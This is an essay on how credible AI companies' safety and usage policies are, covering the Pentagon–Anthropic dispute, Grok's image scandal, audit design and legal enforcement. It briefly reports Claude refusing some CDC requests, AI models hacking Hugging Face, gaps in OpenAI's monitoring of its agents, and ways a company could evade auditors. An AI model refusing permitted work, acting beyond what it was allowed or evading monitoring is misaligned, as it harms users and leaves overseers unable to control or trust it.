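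The argument works best when one release makes a danger available to everyone, and less well when each additional model makes misuse easier or cheaper. Such clauses also let the least careful company influence everyone else's safeguards. Suppose three developers rate their safeguards at 9 out of 10, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 4. Each of the three could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the rival. The public would then lose almost half of the three companies' protection without any of them violating its policy.

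Anthropic's change is harder to judge. Its 2023 framework committed the company to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved much of the stricter material into the industry-wide part. In return, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of planned safety work.

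Since 2023, Anthropic had found tests for dangerous capabilities less conclusive than it had hoped, and governments had not introduced the rules it had expected. Inconclusive tests are a good reason to replace a sharp threshold with a fuller risk report, but uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is not in itself a reason to be less willing to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. New information therefore explains some of the revision, but competition better explains why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, much as models of an AI race would predict.

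### What happened when Grok undressed people

xAI's image scandal shows what can happen when a company's product is more permissive than its written policy. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to edit photographs of real women so that they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

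xAI's usage policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. Some of the images clearly broke it. Others were less clear, because a picture of someone in a bikini isn't necessarily pornographic, however humiliating it is for a person who never posed for it. The bigger failure was in the product. xAI had marketed a "spicy" setting for its image tools, and neither Grok's refusals nor its filters stopped the requests.

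Regulators acted before the company made any substantial change. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X and xAI on 5 January. Four days later, X limited Grok's image tool on its platform to paying subscribers. The British government criticised this for turning the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, California's attorney general announced another investigation, and X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The European Commission opened its own investigation later that month.

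The explicit rule against "undressing or nudifying real persons" is in the policy dated August 2026. During the scandal itself, the company changed the product after regulators acted. Bad publicity probably also mattered, because users and journalists had been complaining since the first days of January. But the first restriction still let subscribers use the feature, which suggests that publicity alone had not convinced the company to drop it.

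### The Pentagon's demand

While regulators were pressing xAI to restrict Grok, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, was pressing Anthropic to loosen its usage policy. The dispute is the best-documented case of a large customer trying to change such a policy, because a court later examined emails about it.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's version of the usage policy was already looser than the commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. In July 2025, the Pentagon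 awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with those restrictions in place.

That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered similar wording in every AI services contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said many other Pentagon vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might invoke a law to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

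Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic later presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

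Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be fatal. Better test results could in principle change that position. It also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency that promised to obey the law could still buy many kinds of personal data and use AI to combine them into a detailed record of someone's life.

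The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses its tools, within the law. It also had a practical objection. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to depend on a company answering the phone during an attack. Writing for a think tank aligned with the administration, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but shouldn't reserve control over lawful military uses.

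This is a strong argument for buying from another supplier, but a weaker one for calling Anthropic a potential saboteur. Anthropic never disputed the case for switching, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do so. The Pentagon's conduct also undermined the saboteur claim, since Michael wrote to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

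Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in the contract, though both sides sometimes argued as if Anthropic could control what the Pentagon did with the model. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems. If an analyst had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have found out only if someone had told the company.

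### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March. On 27 August, she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had misused the 2010 law behind the designation. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic. Lin emphasised that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

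In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend a separate designation made under a 2018 law on government supply-chain security. On 25 September, it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the military considered authorised and necessary, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

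The judges differed mainly over how much evidence the government needed to justify that fear. Lin held that the Pentagon had to give some reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage a model, and that it had given none. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao were more willing to defer to the Pentagon. At the hearing in May, they suggested that AI's unpredictability, combined with distrust of the supplier, could be enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their concern has some basis, because a company trains its refusal standard into a model and a customer can't easily inspect the result. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court record contains no sign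 that the company had caused the refusals on purpose.

The dispute is unresolved. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 when sitting in full. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal against Lin's ruling. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling rejects the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

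Even a complete victory would not restore Anthropic's contracts. By June, the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other AI suppliers, according to MeriTalk.

### The contract that OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government cut ties with Anthropic. The contract allowed use for all lawful purposes, a term Anthropic had refused to accept. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's concerns but would protect against them by running the models only in the cloud, where it could keep its own safety filters, and by keeping employees with security clearances involved. It argued that this was safer than relying on contractual limits alone.

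A filter that blocks a request can do more than a contract clause that nobody checks, and Anthropic could see little of the Pentagon's use of Claude. But OpenAI has to decide what the filter blocks, and if the contract allows every lawful use, the Pentagon can object when OpenAI blocks a lawful one. In a memo to Anthropic staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater".

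Critics of the published wording pointed out that it mostly cited existing laws and policies, which a government can change or interpret generously. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added an explicit statement that the system would not intentionally be used for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original deal had looked rushed and opportunistic. Public criticism strengthened this one limit, but the word "intentionally" leaves room for argument about whether it covers a search that targets foreigners and also gathers Americans' data.

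The episode supports both views of how companies behave under pressure. The Pentagon persuaded Anthropic to give up most of its restrictions, apparently not because of new information about safety. Yet Anthropic kept two at great expense, which a company that cared only about short-term profit probably would not have done. But the chance of detection, p in the formula G < p × L + B, was close to 1, because newspapers were following the negotiations and Amodei had publicly defended the limits. If Anthropic had given in, it could have lost staff and customers who had believed him. The case is good evidence that a company may keep a prominent promise even when doing so is expensive, but not that it would keep an obscure one.

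One company's refusal can also do little by itself to protect the public. The Pentagon could replace Claude because other suppliers accepted its terms. Anthropic's restriction doesn't cover the replacement systems, so Americans worried about surveillance now depend mainly on the law and on the other suppliers' contracts.

### Other rules kept at a cost

Anthropic has given further examples of choosing safety over revenue. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that the company held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. The government's dealings with Anthropic support part of this. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, and in April it announced a programme offering the model for cyber defence.

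These are real costs, but Amodei chose the examples while defending his company's record. A complete list would also include the times Anthropic considered a costly precaution and decided against it. Some of the choices also had commercial advantages. A cautious release reduces the risk of a disastrous cyberattack carried out with Anthropic's model, and turning away Chinese-controlled firms makes it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Claude.

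Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

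This could work because AI companies compete intensely for a small number of skilled researchers. A recruiting advantage is an example of a private benefit, B, that a company gets from behaving well. But recruits can reward only behavior they know about. They may notice that a company publishes its system prompts or employs a large safety team, but are unlikely to know how quickly it closes the account of a customer who sells fake reviews. Amodei accepts that commercial competition can also produce a race to the bottom, and offers no measurements showing which effect is stronger.

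### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then met. Anthropic would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

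Competition can't easily explain why a company would give up part of its lead. New information is a better explanation. In September, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that safety work needed time to catch up. Anthropic may also have wanted a better reputation, since it had filed to go public a month earlier and was campaigning for legislation to slow the whole industry. But investors might equally have disliked the delay.

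The delay probably hurt Anthropic more than it slowed the arrival of dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the forecasters think is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one large training run but continued its other research, so the run can use whatever its researchers discover in the meantime.

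Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The forecasters expect this to matter more if Anthropic continues the practice as AI takes over more of AI research. In that case, it would delay the full automation of such research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These estimates come from a model with many uncertain assumptions, so the comparison between the two measures is more useful than the exact numbers.

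The delay was also partly meant to make the model more secure and better aligned, which the forecasters' estimate of timing doesn't measure. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the public could benefit even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date.

Outsiders had trouble judging whether Anthropic had given anything up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished training other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake delay would probably lead an employee to speak out. Both arguments are plausible, but neither reader could cite a record of what Anthropic had planned to train in November.

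Anthropic chose this delay nine months after dropping its general commitment to pause, which is evidence that the company will sometimes slow down without being bound to. But its models were among the best in the world at the time. It is much less certain that Anthropic would do the same after falling six months behind a rival, and no published rule now requires it to.

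## What kind of outside checking would make a policy credible?

An auditor with access to Anthropic's training plans and computing records could have checked whether its six-week delay was genuine. In a third-party audit like this, an auditor who isn't part of the company checks its conduct against stated rules. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so outsiders also need a reason to believe the findings.

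### Auditors who report what their clients want

Pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, show how badly outside checking can go wrong when companies hire their own auditors. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. The auditor each plant hired was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases.

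The rules included sensible safeguards. Auditors needed technical degrees, the regulator recertified them every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. So some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

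*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities for a new system.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't shop for a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then rechecked a random fifth of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees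 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants that had kept the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, with most readings just below it. In the back-checks, 59 percent of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

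The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all the difference came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The size of the effect depends on a few extreme readings at plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings shrank the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a history of violations.

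The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator seldom took severe action against a plant that was slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities more than 70 percent of the time. In the formula G < p × L + B, honest audits raised p, the chance of detection. They changed plants' behaviour because L, the penalty, was already large.

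Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. This suggests the bonus helped, although something else might have changed at the same time. The changes probably also depend on one another to work. Back-checks are a weak deterrent if a plant can reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again, and a higher fee without back-checks may just pay more to an auditor that never takes the measurements.

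Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

The six companies that signed the 2026 accord have agreed to hire their own auditors, much as plants did under Gujarat's old system. To copy Gujarat's new system, they could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors and send a second team to repeat part of each audit. Assignments would probably need to last several years, because an auditor would take a long time to learn how an AI company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

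Back-checks would also be harder. A factory's boiler is much the same ten days later, but an AI company may have changed its model, filters or system prompt by then. Unless the company saved the exact version the first auditor tested, the second team couldn't tell a false report from an honest one on an older version.

Even an honest audit might have less effect on an AI company than on a factory in Gujarat, where the regulator can cut off the electricity. The accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, which has no comparable power.

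### A privacy seal that attracted worse websites

A certificate can also mislead people if the certifier hardly checks anything. TRUSTe, an American organisation, sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission endorsed such programmes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the TRUSTe seal was a sign of a trustworthy site. The study used ratings from SiteAdvisor to compare 924 popular sites that had the seal with more than 500,000 that didn't. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. By these ratings, 5.4 percent of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the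 sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for site popularity, and when the comparison covered only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

This is an example of adverse selection. A site that sends junk mail has more use for a reassuring seal than a site that people already trust, and TRUSTe made the seal easy to get by relying mainly on what applicants said about themselves. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe also charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year, so turning them away would have cost it money.

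TRUSTe's members appear to have become less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of its 1,554 members in January 2006. However, Edelman had to judge the earlier members by how their sites behaved later.

TRUSTe disputed the study, arguing that SiteAdvisor wasn't an authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe had a point. Its rules didn't limit how much email a site could send, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's test without breaking any promise. But many visitors probably took the seal as a sign of good conduct generally.

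TRUSTe's own record later gave another reason for doubt. The FTC (2015) settled a complaint alleging that, between 2006 and 2013, TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised. TRUSTe had to pay $200,000, which is less than $200 for each check it allegedly skipped.

A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, seems to have done better. Only 3 of its 287 sites in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy, although the sample was too small to show that they were safer than uncertified sites. BBBOnLine's checks were slow, and it had issued only 631 certificates in total. It later stopped accepting new applicants.

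A seal for AI companies could fail in the same way. If an auditor only confirmed that a company had a usage policy and a team to enforce it, almost any company could pass. Certification under Responsible Care had a similar weakness, since auditors checked procedures rather than results. A company with a lax policy could also pass a rigorous audit if the auditor checked only whether the company followed its own rules.

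### What an auditor would need to see

To judge whether a company keeps to its usage policy, an auditor has to trace each rule from the published text to what happens to customers who break it. The auditor has to check six things, each of which requires a different kind of access.

| What to check | Access the auditor needs | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Current and past policies, and the instructions given to reviewers | Keep details that would help people evade detection confidential |
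| Model behaviour | Freedom to send large numbers of test requests to the models that customers use | Stop the company from seeing the tests or training on them |
| Filters | The ability to switch them on and off, and a record of their settings | Test in a secure environment |
| Logs | A random sample of conversations and accounts | Remove names, and let only totals leave the building |
| Bans | The date of each flag, warning and closure, and what the customer paid | Use codes instead of customers' names |
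| Exceptions | A full list of exempted customers, with contracts and approvals | Use staff with security clearance for government work |

A company might publicly ban all fake reviews but privately tell the staff who enforce the ban to ignore small orders, so an auditor would start with the internal instructions. The auditor would then send the model requests like those in a refusal benchmark, once with the filters on and once with them off, to learn whether the model or the filter stopped each one.

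The records of bans would show how the company treats paying customers. The auditor could select flagged business accounts at random, count the days until the company reviewed, warned or closed each one, and add up what the customer paid in the meantime. Comparing large accounts with small ones would show whether big customers got more time. The list of exceptions would help the auditor separate violations the company missed from uses it approved.

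Auditors could also pose as customers, as teenagers did for the FTC in American game shops. An auditor could get the board's permission, open 50 accounts for invented marketing agencies without telling the staff who enforce the policy, request fake reviews and time the company's response. This would be close to a Gujarat back-check, because the staff wouldn't know which customers were real. The auditor would have to make sure nobody published the reviews.

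Outside testers with deep access can find problems they would otherwise miss. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that such testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

The logs raise the most serious privacy problem, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and business plans. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, and that the law on it is underdeveloped. A company could remove names and contact details before an auditor read the logs, but an auditor who couldn't see that forty accounts belonged to one agency would miss the pattern. Replacing each name with a code that stayed the same across accounts would be better.

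*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests further protections. Auditors could work at the company's offices or on monitored computers, and sign confidentiality agreements with penalties for leaks. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see confidential files but take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. An AI model could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. This would protect users well, but the auditor would depend on the summary, so the audited company shouldn't control the model that writes it.

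In principle, secure computing systems could let an auditor test a model without seeing the company's secrets, while keeping the tests hidden from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose an auditor reads n conversations, chosen at random, and finds no violations. If the true share of violations is r, the chance of this happening is

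(1 − r)ⁿ

If an auditor finds no violations in a random sample of n conversations, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the violation rate is below about 3/n. Finding none in 3,000 conversations therefore shows that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 break the rules. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 conversations with no violations.

Even at that low rate, a company handling a billion conversations a month could have up to 100,000 that break the rules. Finding just one violation among the 30,000 would also raise the upper limit from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.6 in 10,000.

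One person reading 30,000 conversations at one minute each would need about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. The public might want an AI to help with weapons in no more than 1 in a million conversations. Checking that limit would require 3 million conversations and 50,000 hours of reading, so the auditor would probably use an AI model as a grader.

A clean result is less reassuring when the grader misses some violations. If the grader catches a share s of violations and finds none in n conversations, the upper limit on the violation rate becomes 3/(s × n). An auditor whose grader catches half of all violations therefore needs 60,000 conversations instead of 30,000 to reach a limit of 1 in 10,000.

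The grader will also flag innocent conversations. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of the 30,000, a person will have to reread about 300 conversations. Rereading them takes only a day, but it won't uncover the violations the grader missed.

To estimate how many violations the grader misses, the auditor can secretly add known violations to the sample. If the grader finds 90 out of 100, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 84 percent of violations like those. Real violations may be harder to spot, though, because the people responsible often disguise them. Graders may also disagree about what counts as a violation, as the AI judges did in Zhang and colleagues' study of OpenAI's Model Spec. If they disagree because a rule is unclear, a larger sample won't fix the problem.

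The auditor must also draw the sample, since a company that chose the conversations could leave out embarrassing ones. The sample should include whole accounts as well as single conversations, because fake reviews ordered one at a time show up only across an account. Most accounts in a random sample would probably be small, so the auditor should include extra accounts from among those that pay the most, to find out whether the company tolerates valuable customers who break its rules.

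Sampling accounts would also let an auditor estimate how many violators a company missed, which ban totals don't show. Suppose a company has correctly banned 1 million accounts and has 100 million still open. If an auditor checks 30,000 open accounts at random and finds 30 that break the rules, about 100,000 open accounts probably do, so the company has caught about 91 percent of violators. If the auditor finds 3,000, about 10 million open accounts probably break the rules, and the company has caught about 9 percent of violators.

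### Four levels of assurance

These calculations assume that the company hands over complete and genuine logs. Audits differ in how much they rely on trusting the company, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make these differences clear. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Estimated cost |
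|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Basic failures of safeguards, and obvious gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in other areas, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
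| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit could show that a model usually refuses to write fake reviews. It probably wouldn't expose a company that knowingly kept fake review agencies as customers, because auditors at this level largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, auditors interview staff in several departments and compare decision records with the written policy, so they might discover the agencies if they examined the right accounts. If managers were hiding those accounts, finding them would probably take an AAL-3 audit.

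Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would become so within months. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best, and AAL-4 infeasible with the methods then available.

Ansari's review of ways to govern AI models in use also suggests that a dishonest company would be hard to check. It covers 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement, 15 of which rely on technology already in commercial use. But Ansari considers them ready only where the company running the model cooperates and the users trying to evade them are not highly capable.

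Cost is a smaller obstacle to outside checking than technology. Even several million dollars a year is little compared with the $40 million our hypothetical company could earn by tolerating fake review agencies.

Audits of AI companies can go out of date within days. An engineer might relax a filter the week after an auditor tested it, or the company might give one customer a version with weaker safeguards that the auditor never saw. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to specify the model version and safety settings it covers, and to become invalid if these change significantly. They also want continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

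Their proposals for keeping auditors independent address some of the problems in Gujarat. An auditor's pay should never depend on the result, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company should provide the money. Auditors in other fields often limit how much of their income comes from one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent, but this may be impractical with so few leading AI companies. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

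The paper also proposes a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models, so they may have a professional interest in more auditing, although closer inspection of auditors would make their own work less comfortable.

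### Who counts as an auditor?

The 2026 accord doesn't specify a level of assurance or who is qualified to provide it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it also doesn't define independence or cover how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise while undergoing very different audits. One might even hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was now assessing. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of auditors' work.

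Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. The professional auditor who wrote for Federal News Network also has a commercial interest, and argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The evidence from Gujarat supports this argument, since many auditors there charged less than the measurements would have cost them.

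Not all the critics sell audits. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This problem is more basic than auditors' qualifications, because even a highly qualified and honest auditor could miss the fake review agencies if the company had asked for only a cybersecurity audit.

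Auditors also need records to examine. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), a commentary on a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the events. If a manager decided over the phone to let a large customer keep its account, an auditor who arrived six months later might find no trace of the decision. To make its policy credible, a company could require staff to record each such decision, with a reason, before the decision takes effect.

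### Licensed private verifiers

Governments could decide who is qualified to check AI models by licensing private verifiers, often called independent verification organisations in proposals. These verifiers would certify that models meet specific requirements or match specific claims. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes other proposals that would create a single testing body, have a government agency approve AI systems before release, or place outside assessors inside AI companies.

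Licensing verifiers would keep out unqualified firms, and a firm that issued worthless certificates could lose its licence. The government would set the requirements without having to employ all the experts needed to check them.

But Gujarat's auditors also needed certificates, which the regulator could withdraw, and false readings were still common under the old system. If AI companies could choose among licensed verifiers, the most lenient might get the most business. A licensing scheme would therefore also need back-checks, and preferably some way to stop companies from picking their own verifier.

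There may also be too few qualified people to license. Illinois has passed an AI safety statute that requires an audit, but Bramwell (2026) observes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the law describes doesn't exist yet. A government could start with a few verifiers, but companies would then have to wait, as websites did for BBBOnLine's slower but stricter seal.

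The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside checks could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

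## What can law add, and what can only a private policy do?

An auditor can find out that a company broke a promise but can't fine it or order it to change. Courts and government agencies can, and American law already gives them several ways to enforce companies' voluntary promises.

### Promises that courts can already enforce

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is "material", meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. A company can violate the Act without intending to deceive anyone, and a promise can be deceptive even if no law required the company to make it.

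Fines often come late because the FTC usually can't seek one for a first false promise under this law. Instead, it negotiates an order with the company and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid nothing in 2011 when it settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, but in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the resulting order.

Deception law protects an AI company's customers better than it protects third parties. If a company promised to keep chats private and then sold them, its customers would have an obvious complaint. If it quietly kept clients that write fake reviews, the FTC would have to show that the company's statements about enforcement affected consumers' choices, and most customers probably never read those statements. Usage policies also tend to reserve the right to ban violators without promising to do so, and company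 lawyers have good reason to keep that wording because a vague promise is harder to break.

The FTC also has to be willing to act. Duball points out that President Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would catch misuse of AI. States have their own deception laws and have been more active. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, alleging that they hid ChatGPT's risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By November 2026, at least eight states were suing the company over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

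Securities law covers what companies tell investors. Investors can sue over a material falsehood in the document a company files to sell shares, even if the company made an honest mistake. This makes Anthropic's disclosure about revenue from rule-breaking customers more reliable than a blog post. But courts often dismiss claims based on general statements about values. In 2019, for example, an appeals court rejected a suit against the insurer Cigna because its statements about integrity and compliance were too generic for investors to rely on. Investors must also have lost money to sue, and a company that profits from breaking its usage policy may not cause them a loss until somebody finds out.

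A usage policy mostly binds the customer, but a large buyer can negotiate a contract that also binds the company, such as one giving a hospital the right to inspect security records. Federal agencies can also use the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly hides a material breach while billing the government can owe three times the government's losses, and an insider who exposes the breach can receive a share of the money recovered. However, buyers enforce the terms they want, and the Pentagon used its purchasing power to remove limits from Anthropic's policy.

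People harmed by an AI system can also sue the company for negligence, and the company's published rules may be evidence of what reasonable care required. OpenAI faces a class action over its models' hack of another AI company, Hugging Face. Duball reports that the plaintiffs rely on a California computer crime law and argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. Damages can be much larger than fines. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But a hotel harmed by fake reviews would first have to discover which model wrote them, then prove how many bookings it lost because of them.

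### California's SB 53

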